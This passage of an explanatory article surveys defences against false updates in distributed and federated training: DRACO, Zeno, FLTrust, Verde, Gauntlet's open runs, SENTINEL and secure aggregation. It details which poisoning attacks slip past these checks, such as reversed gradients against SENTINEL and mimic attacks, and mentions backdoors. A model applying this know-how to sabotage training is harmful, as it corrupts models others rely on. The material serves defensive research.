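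Extra copies can also make up for workers that don't respond. If u′ workers don't respond, with u′ smaller than u, the server may have to compute up to f/(u − u′) gradients, again rounded down. With 19 copies and 15 Byzantine workers, one unresponsive worker raises the maximum from three gradients to five.

To try to reduce the server's work further, Rajesh and colleagues use DRACO's cyclic assignment, in which neighbouring workers share only some of their pieces. Liars can force many computations only if they share many pieces, and the cyclic assignment makes this harder. With as many pieces as workers and 16 copies of each piece, 15 liars can force the server to compute at most 8 pieces instead of 15. But each piece is larger, and a worker computes 16 of them, so the server could do half as much work as one worker. With ten times as many pieces as workers, the limit returns to 15.

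The method of Rajesh and colleagues applies to any set of independent tasks, not just gradients, and recovers each task's result separately. With 150 workers and 150 pieces, each given to 16 workers, the server would receive 2,400 results if every worker sent all its results. Instead, the server chooses one worker per piece to send the result, and the others with that piece reply only whether they agree. The server then receives at most 164 full results, plus the one-bit replies. It still has to show the other workers each result, or a short fingerprint of it, before they can reply.

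All these methods need data that the server can hand out to several workers or compute on itself. Rajput and colleagues state that their server owns the data and can access all of it, and they leave a version for federated learning to future work. Konstantinidis and colleagues say that neither their method nor the ones they compare it with apply to federated learning. Gupta and Vaidya consider workers that hold different data, but the server would then have to check the data as well as the gradients.

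## Why do these checks work in data centres and volunteer computing?

A data centre's machines belong to one operator, while a volunteer project accepts computers from strangers. In both, however, one organiser runs the training and satisfies three conditions:

- It holds all the training data or can fetch it.
- It decides which worker computes what.
- It sees each worker's update separately.

No check described so far needs more than that, and some need less.

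| Check | Data the organiser needs | Must it assign the data? | Must it see each update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss test (Zeno) | A representative sample | No | Yes |
| Reference direction (FLTrust) | A small representative sample | No | Yes |
| Repeated computation (DRACO) | The exact batches that the workers use | Yes | Yes |

An organiser that holds the whole training set can supply the unbiased sample that Zeno requires and give two workers the same batch. It can also shuffle the data before dividing it up, which keeps honest updates similar and makes false ones easier to detect.

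### Faulty machines in a data centre

Most false gradients in a data centre probably come from faults rather than attacks. Xie and colleagues mention bits that flip in memory or during transfer between machines. These faults don't always crash the machine, so a damaged processor can keep sending wrong gradients while the machine seems healthy. With reactive redundancy, the operator can identify that machine and take it out of service.

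Copies only help if they fail independently. If a software bug affects every worker, they will all return the same wrong gradient. A loss test could still catch the error, as long as the server doesn't run the same faulty code.

Intruders are a harder problem, because all these checks depend on the server and its data being trustworthy. The checks can withstand an intruder who controls some of the workers, but not one who gets into the server or changes the stored training data.

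### Volunteers' computers

In 1999 the University of California, Berkeley launched SETI@home, which used volunteers' home computers to search radio-telescope recordings for signals from other civilisations. Its developers later built BOINC, a general platform for such projects. A BOINC project can send each job to two or more volunteers and accept a result once enough of them agree. If they disagree, it sends the job to more volunteers, much like reactive redundancy. It can also send fewer copies of a job to computers with a good record.

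Volunteer computing jobs don't depend on each other, so a project can wait days for a second answer, whereas in synchronous training one slow volunteer delays everyone. Voting also becomes unreliable if one person can register many computers under different names.

Zeno's loss test needs neither a second answer nor an honest majority. Xie and colleagues present volunteer computing as a natural use for it and cite two 2015 projects that ran machine learning in web browsers. However, their own experiments used worker processes they launched themselves.

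### Why honest machines disagree

Volunteers own different kinds of computers, so a vote that requires exact matches can fail even when everyone is honest. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

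Real machines keep more digits, but the same thing happens in the last digits. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) explains that a graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among many parallel threads, and that different GPU models split it differently. Even on one GPU, how the numbers are arranged in memory can change the order in which they are added.

DRACO's one-pass vote can select a liar's answer when honest answers differ even slightly. Suppose two honest workers send 8.000001 and 8.000002, and a liar then sends −100. The server takes the first answer as its candidate and sets the counter to one. The second answer doesn't match exactly, so the counter drops to zero. The server then takes −100 as its new candidate and selects it, although two of the three workers were honest.

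Grouping nearly equal answers, as Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy suggest, works well for a single gradient but less well for a job with thousands of steps, because each step starts from slightly different numbers and the differences can grow. It also rules out comparing hashes, short fingerprints that workers could send instead of whole vectors, because changing a single bit of a vector changes its hash completely.

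BOINC can avoid the problem by sending all copies of a job to computers with the same type of processor and operating system. Arun and colleagues instead wrote RepOps, a library that makes different GPUs add numbers in the same order. Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, in which every entry of the result is a separate sum. RepOps lets the GPU compute different entries in parallel but fixes the order of addition within each one.

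This makes the GPU less efficient, especially for small models. Training a Llama model with about a billion parameters took 67% longer on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and 374% longer on the smaller T4. DistilBERT, with 66 million parameters, took 312% longer on the A100. RepOps also supports only 32-bit arithmetic and a single GPU per worker. Large models usually train on many GPUs and use lower precision to save memory.

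Arun and colleagues compare RepOps with a method that computes at higher precision, rounds the results and records some of the rounding decisions so that another machine can repeat them. That method slows training by only 20% to 40%, but for a model with 1.5 billion parameters it produces 18 megabytes of records per step. It also fails if a rounding error extends beyond the extra digits.

### Finding the first wrong step

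If honest machines agree to the last bit, a client can hand an entire training job to two companies and find out which one is lying if their results differ. Verde does this as follows:

1. Both companies train the model with the same data, settings and random numbers. They save checkpoints along the way and send the client a hash of the final model.
2. If the hashes differ, each company sends the hashes of its checkpoints. A referee, who can be the client, finds the first checkpoint on which they disagree.
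3. The companies repeat only the stretch of training just before that checkpoint, with checkpoints closer together. They continue until the dispute is about a single step.
4. They send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step. The referee finds the first operation on which they disagree. If they agree on its inputs but not on its output, the referee computes it.

With 20 checkpoints at each stage, a dispute over 8,000 steps shrinks to 400 steps, then 20, then one. Each company repeats about 5% of the training. The referee needs roughly a hundredth of the computing resources it takes to run the model.

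This is like the halving game of Hofmeister and colleagues, except that the referee searches a sequence of calculations instead of a sum. The guarantee is also similar, in that one honest company is enough however many others lie. If they all lie, the referee will accept a false result. Arun and colleagues warn that companies renting machines in the same data centre might suffer related faults.

The client has to pay for at least two full training runs, and RepOps adds to the cost of each. Arun and colleagues put the total cost at less than ten times that of ordinary training. The alternative, a cryptographic proof, needs only one company but costs at least 10,000 times as much as the computation it proves.

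### Gauntlet: paying for useful updates

Verde requires the client to fix every detail of the computation in advance. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, argue that an open project may not want this restriction. A volunteer who trains on twice as much data as required sends a better update than the prescribed one, but an exact comparison would reject it. Their system, Gauntlet, instead pays workers according to how much their updates help.

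Gauntlet runs on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays participants in its own tokens. A round works like this:

1. Each worker computes an update and uploads it to cloud storage that everyone can read, within a short time window.
2. A validator, which does the checking that a server would otherwise do, tests some of the updates and revises its scores for the workers.
3. The validator posts the scores, which determine the workers' pay, and names the workers with the highest ones.
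4. Every worker downloads the updates of these top workers, averages them and applies the result to its own copy of the model.

The main test is Zeno's score without the length penalty, computed on a random sample of the training data. The validator takes a smaller step than the one used in training, because a single update is noisier than an average of many, and a full step often raised the loss or gave inconsistent rankings.

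Even so, Lidin and colleagues found that a worker's score could change a lot between rounds although the worker did nothing differently. Comparisons within a round were more reliable, and workers that had processed more data tended to score higher. The validator therefore ranks the workers it tests in each round and combines the rankings over time with OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games.

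A good loss score doesn't prove that a worker did any work. A worker could copy someone else's update before the deadline, since everyone can read the uploads, or register twice and send the same update both times. Gauntlet therefore assigns each worker its own data in every round. The validator measures how much the update lowers the loss on that data and on random data, and records +1 if the loss falls more on the assigned data and −1 if it falls less.

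A moving average of these results shows whether the worker is using its assigned data. If its update does better on that data in 80% of tests, the average approaches 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A copied update comes from someone else's data, so it should do better only about half the time, which keeps the average near zero. The validator multiplies this average by the worker's rating to get the final score, so a copier's score is also near zero.

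The validator also runs quick checks for late, missing or badly formatted updates and for workers whose copy of the model is out of date. To show how current its copy is, each worker sends two values from every block of parameters. Training moves each parameter by a fixed amount per round, so the validator can use these values to estimate how many rounds behind the worker is. A worker more than three rounds behind fails the check. Each failure reduces the worker's moving average by a quarter.

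A worker's pay rises with the square of how far its score is above the lowest score. Someone who splits their GPUs between two workers, each with half the score, would earn half as much in total. This encourages people to run one good worker instead of many weak ones.

### The first open run and its weak points

Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a language model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. Anyone could join without approval. In each round, the workers averaged the updates from the 15 top-scoring workers, and the validators could run the loss test on five workers.

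The resulting model did about as well as one trained conventionally for the same number of rounds. Both models scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the open run's model scored 59.2% and the conventional model scored 58.9%. The open run may have used more data, since Lidin and colleagues could only estimate that it used between 100 and 200 billion tokens (pieces of words), while the conventional run used 120 billion.

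They acknowledge that some malicious behaviour may escape the tests altogether, and that a worker with a good record can send one very harmful update before its score falls. The second weakness is serious because, with five tests per round, at least ten of the 15 updates went into the model without a loss test in that round. The workers that sent them had to pass the quick checks, which don't show whether an update is harmful.

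Gauntlet limits the damage by scaling all updates to the same length before averaging them. It then keeps only the sign of each entry of the average, so no parameter can move by more than one fixed step per round. Lidin and colleagues report that the scaling greatly reduced the effect of Byzantine workers and did not slow training in a simulation where everyone cooperated. But a group of attackers that gets several workers into the top 15 can still push many parameters one step in the wrong direction each round.

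The system also relies on trusting one validator. Several validators can contribute to the scores that determine pay, but the one that has deposited the most tokens chooses the top 15 and supplies the official copy of the model.

### Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) reports using Gauntlet to train a model 60 times as large, with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Participation was again open, but workers were expected to have at least eight B200s, which are expensive data-centre GPUs. Each worker trained for 30 steps, which took about 20 minutes, then sent a heavily compressed update over an ordinary internet connection.

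The table compares the model with two of similar size trained in data centres. K2 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and LLaMA-2-70B on 2 trillion. MMLU is a broad test of academic knowledge, and the other tests cover common sense and school science.

| Test | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9% | 76.0% | 79.6% |
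| PIQA | 81.6% | 82.5% | 82.6% |
| HellaSwag | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| WinoGrande | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0% | 48.0% | 49.4% |

Covenant-72B beats K2 on three of the seven tests and LLaMA-2-70B, a model from 2023, on two. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, judges that people would have been pleased with a model like Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it is a little old-fashioned for 2026.

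At least 70 different workers contributed over the run. On average, 24.4 workers were active in a round, and Gauntlet included updates from 16.9 of them, with a limit of 20. It left out nearly a third of the submissions. Some of these may have been attempts to cheat, but others may have come from honest workers with slow connections or outdated models.

The run shows that an open project can filter updates in this way and still train a large model well. It is much weaker evidence that the filtering resists sabotage, because nobody knows whether any participant tried any. The workers were there to earn tokens, and the easiest way to get them dishonestly is to skip the work, which the assigned-data test is designed to catch. A saboteur might do all the work, pass that test and still add something harmful, such as a backdoor, which ordinary benchmarks would not reveal.

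The run also depended on the organisation behind the blockchain. *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (The Block, 2026) reports that the company behind the model announced in April 2026 that it was leaving Bittensor. The company accused the network's co-founder Jacob Steeves, also an author of the Gauntlet paper, of keeping control of a supposedly decentralised network and suspending the company's token payments. Steeves said he had no power to suspend them, according to *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (The Block, 2026). Whoever is right, the tests can't protect a project from the people who control its validators or payments.

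### When each worker holds only part of the model

Few volunteers own eight data-centre GPUs, and a large model doesn't fit on a home computer. Pipeline parallelism solves this by dividing the model's layers into stages and giving each worker one. A worker receives intermediate results, called activations, from the stage before it, runs its layers on them and passes the new activations on. Gradients then travel back through the stages.

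Pluralis, a company that develops this kind of training, used more than 1,700 consumer GPUs around the world to train a model with 7.5 billion parameters. Its *What is Agora?* lists two larger runs in 2026, one in May with 8 billion parameters and 531.8 billion tokens, and one in September with 13 billion parameters and 62.4 billion tokens. The September run was mainly a test of a new system design. A dashboard snapshot from Pluralis shows the company itself operating 92% of the computing power in the May run, so that run seems to have depended little on strangers.

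In a pipeline, one false activation corrupts everything calculated from it, so honest workers in later stages can look faulty. The loss test doesn't fit well either, because no single worker produces an update to the whole model. Researchers at Pluralis therefore designed a check for the messages between stages, described in *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026).

Several workers share each stage and process different batches. SENTINEL places trusted verifiers between the stages, and every message passes through one of them:

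1. The verifier keeps a moving average of the activations from each stage and another of the gradients.
2. It measures how far each new message is from the average in four ways, such as the average difference and the share of entries with the opposite sign.
3. It flags the message if any of these distances is unusual compared with recent honest ones. The limits adjust during training to keep false alarms rare.
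4. It warns the verifiers further along, so that they don't blame honest workers for errors they have inherited.
5. It bans a worker after five violations, or immediately if a distance is 100 times the limit. A worker can clear a violation with 100 clean steps in a row.

The verifier doesn't repeat any of the workers' calculations, so an ordinary processor can run the check. Dolatabadi and colleagues reject duplication because it would take up half the workers. They also reject random spot checks because some attacks can ruin training within a few steps.

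SENTINEL was tested on a language model with 600 million parameters and 128 workers, a quarter of them malicious. The F1 score in the table combines the share of malicious workers caught with the share of flagged workers that were malicious. A score of 100% means SENTINEL caught every malicious worker and flagged no others. Without an attack, the final loss was 3.82.

| False messages | F1 score | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without |
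|---|---|---|---|
| Activations: all zeros | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations: 100 steps old | 94% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Activations: noise that imitates honest values | 100% | 3.83 | 7.68 |
| Gradients: random values | 100% | 3.82 | 9.60 |
| Gradients: noise that imitates honest values | 88% | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Gradients: reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Gradients: 1% of signs flipped | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

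SENTINEL stopped the attacks that would have ruined the model but missed reversed gradients completely. This is probably because gradients from different batches point in many directions and average to nearly zero, so a reversed gradient is about as far from the average as the original. Zeno handles reversed gradients well because it measures their effect on the loss.

Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that undetected attacks do little harm, and they prove that an attacker who stays below the limit can shift the final model only in proportion to that limit. The harm is still noticeable, since a loss of 3.99 instead of 3.82 means the model gives the correct next token about 16% less probability on average.

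When 37.5% of workers used a random mixture of attacks, the F1 score was between 87% and 90% on three datasets, and the final loss was close to that of training without attacks. On one of these datasets, about one in six accused workers was honest. With a 4-billion-parameter model and 176 workers, the score fell to 80% because SENTINEL missed nearly a third of the attackers. It caught every worker that used knowledge of the moving average to drift slowly away from it, but Dolatabadi and colleagues acknowledge that other strategies might succeed and that they did not address backdoors.

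SENTINEL also needs the first and last stages to be honest, and all workers to be honest during a warm-up period, which lasted 1,000 of the 5,000 steps in the main experiments. Every stage must also have an honest majority, which the experimenters ensured by spreading the attackers evenly. Random placement is riskier. If 32 of 128 workers are malicious and the system assigns all of them at random to 16 stages of eight, the chance that at least one stage loses its honest majority is about 91%.

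Dolatabadi and colleagues give a formula for how many attackers random placement can tolerate. For 16 stages of eight workers each and 95% confidence, the result is negative, so the formula doesn't guarantee safety against even one attacker. With 16 workers per stage, the tolerable number rises to 19 out of 256 workers.

SENTINEL's verifiers suit systems where central machines pass activations from one stage to the next. In its September 2026 run, Pluralis replaced this arrangement with direct connections between workers. This removed a bottleneck but left no point at which a trusted machine could see every message.

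## Why do the checks fail when data stays on user devices?

Kairouz and colleagues note in their survey of federated learning (2019, revised 2021) that defences based on redundancy and shuffling often have rigorous guarantees, but are "not directly applicable in federated settings" because they generally assume that the server can read the data or shuffle it among the workers. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2022) reaches the same conclusion about Zeno, DRACO and DETOX, which it describes as methods for a server that has the entire training dataset.

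Adapted versions of the checks may still be possible, but they would have to replace several capabilities at once, because a server without access to the data can't copy it, sample it or confirm that it is real.

### No second copy to compare

DRACO gives several workers the same batch, so honest workers return identical gradients and the server can use a majority vote to find the correct one. Phones hold different messages and photographs, so their honest updates differ and a vote has no majority. Asking one phone to repeat its calculation would catch a temporary hardware fault, but a malicious phone can send the same false update twice.

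The server could create the missing copies by having phones send their data to each other. Suppose 1,000 phones take part in a round and ten are Byzantine. An exact guarantee then needs 21 copies of each user's data, so 20 other phones would receive it. If the server chose those phones at random, an honest user would have an 18% chance of sending private data to at least one attacker. Even data that reached no attacker would end up on strangers' phones, which federated learning is meant to prevent.

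Shuffling would also require moving data between phones. Without it, honest updates can differ so much that robust rules fail even without attackers. Suppose 51 clients send 1 and 50 send −1. The average is almost 0, but the median and Krum both return 1, ignoring the 50 clients that sent −1. Karimireddy and colleagues saw this effect on a version of MNIST in which some digits were much rarer than others. With 20 workers, all honest, training with the median reached 98% accuracy when the workers had the same mix of digits and 80% when they had different ones. Plain averaging reached 99% in both cases.

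### A server sample that reverses the ranking

Zeno and FLTrust don't need a second copy of anyone's data, but they can fail completely if the server's own sample isn't representative.

Suppose the clients' loss is x²/2, which is lowest at x = 0, while the loss on the server's examples is (x − 2)²/2, which is lowest at x = 2. The model is at x = 1, with γ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.01. An honest client sends the true gradient, 1, and a dishonest one sends −1.

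| Update | x after the step | Clients' loss | Server's loss | Zeno's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.125 | −0.635 |
| −1 (false) | 1.5 | 1.125 | 0.125 | 0.365 |

Both losses start at 0.5. The honest update improves the model for the clients but gets the lower score. If the server's sample were representative, the two updates would swap scores. FLTrust fails in the same way. The server's own gradient is −1, so the dishonest client gets a trust score of 1 and the honest client gets 0.

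The ranking is reversed only between 0 and 2. At x = 10, the clients' gradient is 10 and the server's is 8, so both point the same way and the tests work. An operator could therefore see nothing wrong in the early rounds of training. Even if every client were honest, FLTrust would bring the model from 10 down towards 2 but never below it, because FLTrust scales every update to the length of g₀, which shrinks to zero at 2. The clients' loss would then settle at 2 instead of 0.

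Such a total reversal is unlikely in a model with millions of parameters. The server's gradient will only partly agree with the clients' gradients, so only experiments can show how much harm a given mismatch does.

The server can't measure the mismatch directly, because it has no client data to compare its sample with. *SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) adds that with phones the server often has no labelled data. Even a good sample of all users may not match those who take part in a particular round. Kairouz and colleagues point out that if phones train only while charging, updates computed at different times of day may reflect people's work schedules. Phones that connect when few others do, such as those of night-shift workers, may also be over-represented.

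### Two worlds with the same updates

Suppose ten clients train a model with one parameter. At every point x, clients 1 to 8 send the gradient x, and clients 9 and 10 send x − 5. Two quite different situations would produce these updates:

- In world A, everyone is honest. Clients 9 and 10 have unusual data, and their loss is (x − 5)²/2, while everyone else's is x²/2. The average loss is lowest at x = 1.
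- In world B, clients 9 and 10 are Byzantine and pretend to have such data. The honest clients' average loss is lowest at x = 0.

The server receives the same vectors in both worlds in every round, so it must output the same model. An output of 1 is wrong in world B, and an output of 0 is wrong in world A. The best compromise is 0.5, where the honest loss exceeds its minimum by 0.125 in either world. Any other output gives a larger excess in one of them.

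Karimireddy and colleagues use this argument to prove a general limit. Let ζ² be the average squared distance of honest gradients from their mean, and let μ be the curvature of the loss. In the worst case, every algorithm leaves the honest loss above its minimum by an amount on the order of (f/n)·ζ²/μ. Neither further training nor more data per client can reduce this error. More examples from clients 9 and 10, for instance, would only confirm that their gradient is x − 5. More data did help in the setting that Yin and colleagues studied, where all workers drew their examples from the same distribution.

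A server can use its own data to distinguish world A from world B. In a data centre, the server can recompute the gradients of workers 9 and 10 because it has the examples it gave them. If a server instead had a representative sample of genuine users, about a fifth of its examples would be of the unusual kind in world A, and none would be in world B. But if the sample misses the unusual users in world A, the data will wrongly point to world B.

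In the mimic attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues designed, all the Byzantine workers copy one honest worker's updates instead of inventing their own. No filter can identify the copies as false, since they are genuine updates. The next table gives accuracy on MNIST with 25 workers, five of them Byzantine. Centred clipping limits how far each update can pull the result away from a starting guess.

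| Rule | Workers have similar data | Workers have different data |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% |
| Median | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% |
| Centred clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% |

The attack hardly affects the average, because the five copies only make one honest worker count six times. It does far more damage to Krum and the median, which favor typical updates, because the copies can make an unusual worker's update look typical.

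These results also show that a server can sometimes do well without knowing who is lying. Centred clipping lost less than two percentage points. When Karimireddy and colleagues averaged random pairs of updates before applying each rule, a step they call bucketing, the geometric median recovered to 91.2%, but Krum reached only 53.2%. The limit from the two worlds still applies to all these rules, but this attack doesn't push every rule to it.

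Other attacks exploit the same ambiguity. Tripathi and colleagues tested defences on CIFAR-10 with the classes divided very unevenly among clients, and Krum's mean accuracy across their attacks was 26% to 28%. Their own defence checks for updates that point in unusual directions compared with earlier rounds. It gave no consistent advantage against label flipping, because updates computed from wrong labels can point in the same directions as honest ones.

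A server that rejects every unusual update will also reject updates from honest users. Kairouz and colleagues warn that federated learning can include a long tail of users whose updates look like noise. If the server rejects updates from people who write in a less common language, for example, the model may never learn to serve them.

### When honest clients can correct a liar

The two worlds differ because the best model for clients 9 and 10 is not the best model for the other clients. *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization* (Gupta and Vaidya, 2020) works out exactly how much agreement between clients is necessary to rule out such cases. It examines when a server can find a model that exactly minimises the honest clients' total loss, even when up to f of the n clients are Byzantine.

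They prove that, for convex, differentiable losses, this is possible if and only if the clients satisfy a condition that later papers call 2f-redundancy. The condition is that a model is best for all the honest clients together exactly when it is best for any n − 2f of them.

For example, suppose four clients each measure the same quantity once, at times 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the correct values are 1, 3, 5 and 7. They want to fit a straight line. Any two clients have enough data to find it, but one alone does not. With n = 4 and f = 1, n − 2f is 2, so the condition holds. If the last client reports 0 instead of 7, the correct line still passes through three of the four reports, and no other line does. The server can therefore find the correct line even though no two clients hold the same data.

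With three clients and one false report, the condition fails because n − 2f is 1 and one measurement doesn't determine a line. Each pair of reports gives a different line, and the server has no way to identify the correct one.

The proof that the condition is necessary again compares cases that the server cannot tell apart. Suppose every client appears honest, but client 5 might be a liar imitating an honest client. To be right in either case, the server's model must minimise the total loss both with and without client 5, so client 5's own gradient must be zero at that model. The same reasoning applies to every other client, so a single model must be best for each of them individually.

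The data from any n − 2f clients must also be enough to identify that model. Otherwise, some other model would fit those n − 2f clients equally well, and f malicious clients could act as if their data favored it. The remaining f honest clients would disagree with them, and the server could not tell which group of f was honest.

Gupta and Vaidya compare their condition to error-correcting codes, in which the uncorrupted symbols must be enough to recover the message. DRACO's server creates this redundancy by giving copies of the same data to several workers, but in federated learning the clients' data must already contain it.

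How likely 2f-redundancy is to hold depends on why the clients are training together. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Federated Local SGD under 2f-Redundancy* (2021) says the condition holds trivially when all clients draw data from the same distribution. If their data differs, the condition requires any n − 2f honest clients to have enough information to solve the whole problem. The other 2f clients then add nothing new, except perhaps by reducing noise. Other clients are less able to check a client when its data contributes more information that nobody else has.

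Noise also breaks the exact condition. If the first three measurements were 1.1, 2.9 and 5.2, no line would pass through all of them. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021) therefore allows for some error. Gupta, Liu and Vaidya (2021) summarise the result in *Redundancy in cost functions for Byzantine fault-tolerant federated learning*. If leaving out up to f of any n − f honest clients moves the best model by at most ε, some algorithm can guarantee an error of at most 2ε. Unless this condition holds, no algorithm can guarantee an error of ε or less. The result assumes exact losses, without the randomness of SGD. Every group of clients satisfies the condition for some ε, but if their data differ greatly, that ε may be too large for the guarantee to be useful.

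Gupta and Vaidya also offer a weaker guarantee that needs no redundancy, as long as losses are never negative. The server tries every group of n − f clients and picks the group with the lowest possible total loss. In the ten-client example, it would pick clients 1 to 8 and set x to 0. This is the right answer in world B. In world A, where the fair answer is x = 1, this choice raises the loss of clients 9 and 10 from 8 to 12.5 each. The guarantee allows this because it lets the server ignore up to f honest clients.

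A large neural network might avoid the problem by fitting everyone's data. If one model is best for every honest client, their gradients all shrink to zero as training approaches it, and false gradients become easier to recognise. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach an optimum despite Byzantine clients, and they argue that large models usually meet this condition in practice.

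Besides a large model, their theorem requires the differences between honest gradients to stay small compared with the average gradient throughout training. If one client in ten is Byzantine and the server uses bucketing and the geometric median, the constants in the proof require the mean squared difference to be below about 1% of the average gradient's squared length. Those constants may be loose, but some disagreements between clients can't be fitted by a shared model of any size. If two people finish the same sentence with different words, a shared keyboard model can't give both of them their preferred word unless its input identifies who is typing.

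### Correct calculations on invented data

In world B, the liars claim to have a loss of (x − 5)²/2, which is the loss on one example with the value 5. They could invent that example and prove that they had computed its gradient correctly, and the server would still have no way to distinguish the two worlds.

Farhadkhani and colleagues show that such a proof may exclude very little. In their personalised setting, a penalty keeps each user's own model close to the shared one. If the penalty is the squared distance between the two models, every possible vector is a valid gradient for some user's model, so a server that accepted only valid gradients would have to accept any vector. If the penalty is based on the unsquared distance, valid gradients cannot exceed a fixed length, which limits how much one user can influence the shared model.

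Proofs of correct computation can help in some settings because they confine an attacker to vectors that some data could produce. Kairouz and colleagues conjecture that attackers who can change updates freely are strictly more powerful than those who can only change their data, but add that more people may be able to change their data. Anyone can type misleading text into a phone, but sending an arbitrary vector requires tampering with the software. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022), however, argues that protecting training from poisoned data is as hard as protecting it from false gradients, at least where the equivalence proved by Farhadkhani and colleagues applies.

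Verifying where data came from doesn't ensure that it is accurate either. Farhadkhani and colleagues recommend training only on data with a cryptographic signature from a known source, but warn that real users may still have reasons to mislead. For example, a company may want a recommendation system to favour its products. Kairouz and colleagues suggest that a phone's hardware might certify that an update was computed from pictures taken by its own camera. That would rule out downloaded images, but the owner could still photograph a screen or label a picture incorrectly.

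Honest clients can also have corrupted data. A software bug might invert the colours of every image before training, and the phone would correctly compute a gradient from the corrupted images. In a data centre, engineers could find this bug by looking at the images, but Kairouz and colleagues note that the server in federated learning can't detect such errors directly.

Some tasks have no agreed standard for what counts as false. Farhadkhani and colleagues give the example of hate speech moderation, where genuine users disagree about which words are abusive. A client with an extreme opinion can always say its data is sincere, and rejecting it as an outlier may silence a minority.

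### Updates the server cannot see

Keeping the data on the phone doesn't fully protect it, because even a server that follows the protocol can inspect each client's update and may be able to infer sensitive information about the underlying data (*DisAgg*, 2026). Many federated systems therefore use secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum of the updates.

One common method hides each update by adding random numbers to it that cancel out in the sum. Suppose three clients have the updates 2, 3 and 4, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 117 becomes 17. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. The numbers are 40 for the first and second clients, 75 for the first and third, and 10 for the second and third.

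| Client | Update | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 + 40 + 75 | 17 |
| Second | 3 | 3 − 40 + 10 | 73 |
| Third | 4 | 4 − 75 − 10 | 19 |

The server adds 17, 73 and 19 to get 109, which wraps around to the correct total of 9. It can't infer anything about the updates from any one of these numbers alone.

Now suppose the third client enters 54 instead of 4. It sends 69, and the total becomes 59. The server may suspect that 59 is too high, but 17, 73 and 69 all look random, so it can't tell which client is responsible. Zeno can't score the three updates, FLTrust can't compute their cosines, and DRACO can't compare them with copies. *CQSA* (2026) acknowledges that protecting individual updates also limits the server's ability to detect Byzantine behaviour.

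The server can still test the total and discard the whole round if the total looks harmful. But if 1% of clients are Byzantine and each round includes 1,000 clients, practically every round will have at least one Byzantine client. The server must then either accept rounds that contain false updates or discard nearly all the honest clients' updates.

Secure aggregation works well for averages because an average only needs addition. Medians, distances between updates and loss tests need other operations. Kairouz and colleagues reported that researchers had approximated the geometric median with a few secure sums, but that it was unclear which other robust rules could run efficiently this way. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (September 2026) still said it was unclear whether robust rules were compatible with existing secure aggregation.

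Newer protocols can run some robust rules on updates while keeping them hidden. *PRoVeFL* (2026) does this with encryption, and *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025) splits the work between two servers, neither of which sees an individual update. Such protocols still can't supply a representative sample or show that a client's data is real.

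### The cost of repeating work on phones

Even if privacy were no obstacle, phones would be poorly suited to redundancy because it can increase communication, which is often their main limit. Phones use Wi-Fi or slower connections, whereas Kairouz and colleagues note that data centres have very fast networks, so computation is more often the bottleneck there. Federated learning aims, among other things, to reduce communication, and the survey lists reconciling this aim with redundancy as an open problem.

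Repetition also uses battery power and takes time. A phone may have to leave a round if its owner picks it up or unplugs it, or if it loses its connection. Suppose 5% of phones drop out of an ordinary round, and the risk grows with the length of the job. With three copies of each piece, every phone does three times as much work, so about 14% would drop out. All three phones with a given piece would finish only 63% of the time. Otherwise, the server would have too few answers to outvote a false one.

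The overhead of reactive redundancy falls as the server excludes Byzantine workers, but a server working with phones has little chance to benefit from this. A typical phone takes part only once, and Kairouz and colleagues note that the server may not be able to address it individually.

### Phones and hospitals

A group of hospitals or banks can restore some of what the checks need by writing the necessary rights into a contract, because the members know each other's identities. This would be impractical with millions of phone owners.

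| What the check needs | Phones | Hospitals or banks |
|---|---|---|
| A second computation on the same data | Strangers would receive private data | An auditor could repeat the calculation on site |
| A representative sample | Hard to collect and hard to verify | Each member could contribute examples to a shared test set |
| Genuine data | The server can't inspect it | An auditor could compare it with the original records |
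| Visible updates | Secure aggregation hides them | Members could agree to show them to the server or an auditor |
| A track record | A typical phone takes part once | The server sees the same members in most rounds |

The auditor could use random spot checks, like those of Gupta and Vaidya, instead of checking everything. A hospital couldn't predict which rounds the auditor would repeat, and it would have much more to lose than an anonymous phone user if it were caught. Communication is also less likely to be the main bottleneck, so repeating some of the work is more practical.

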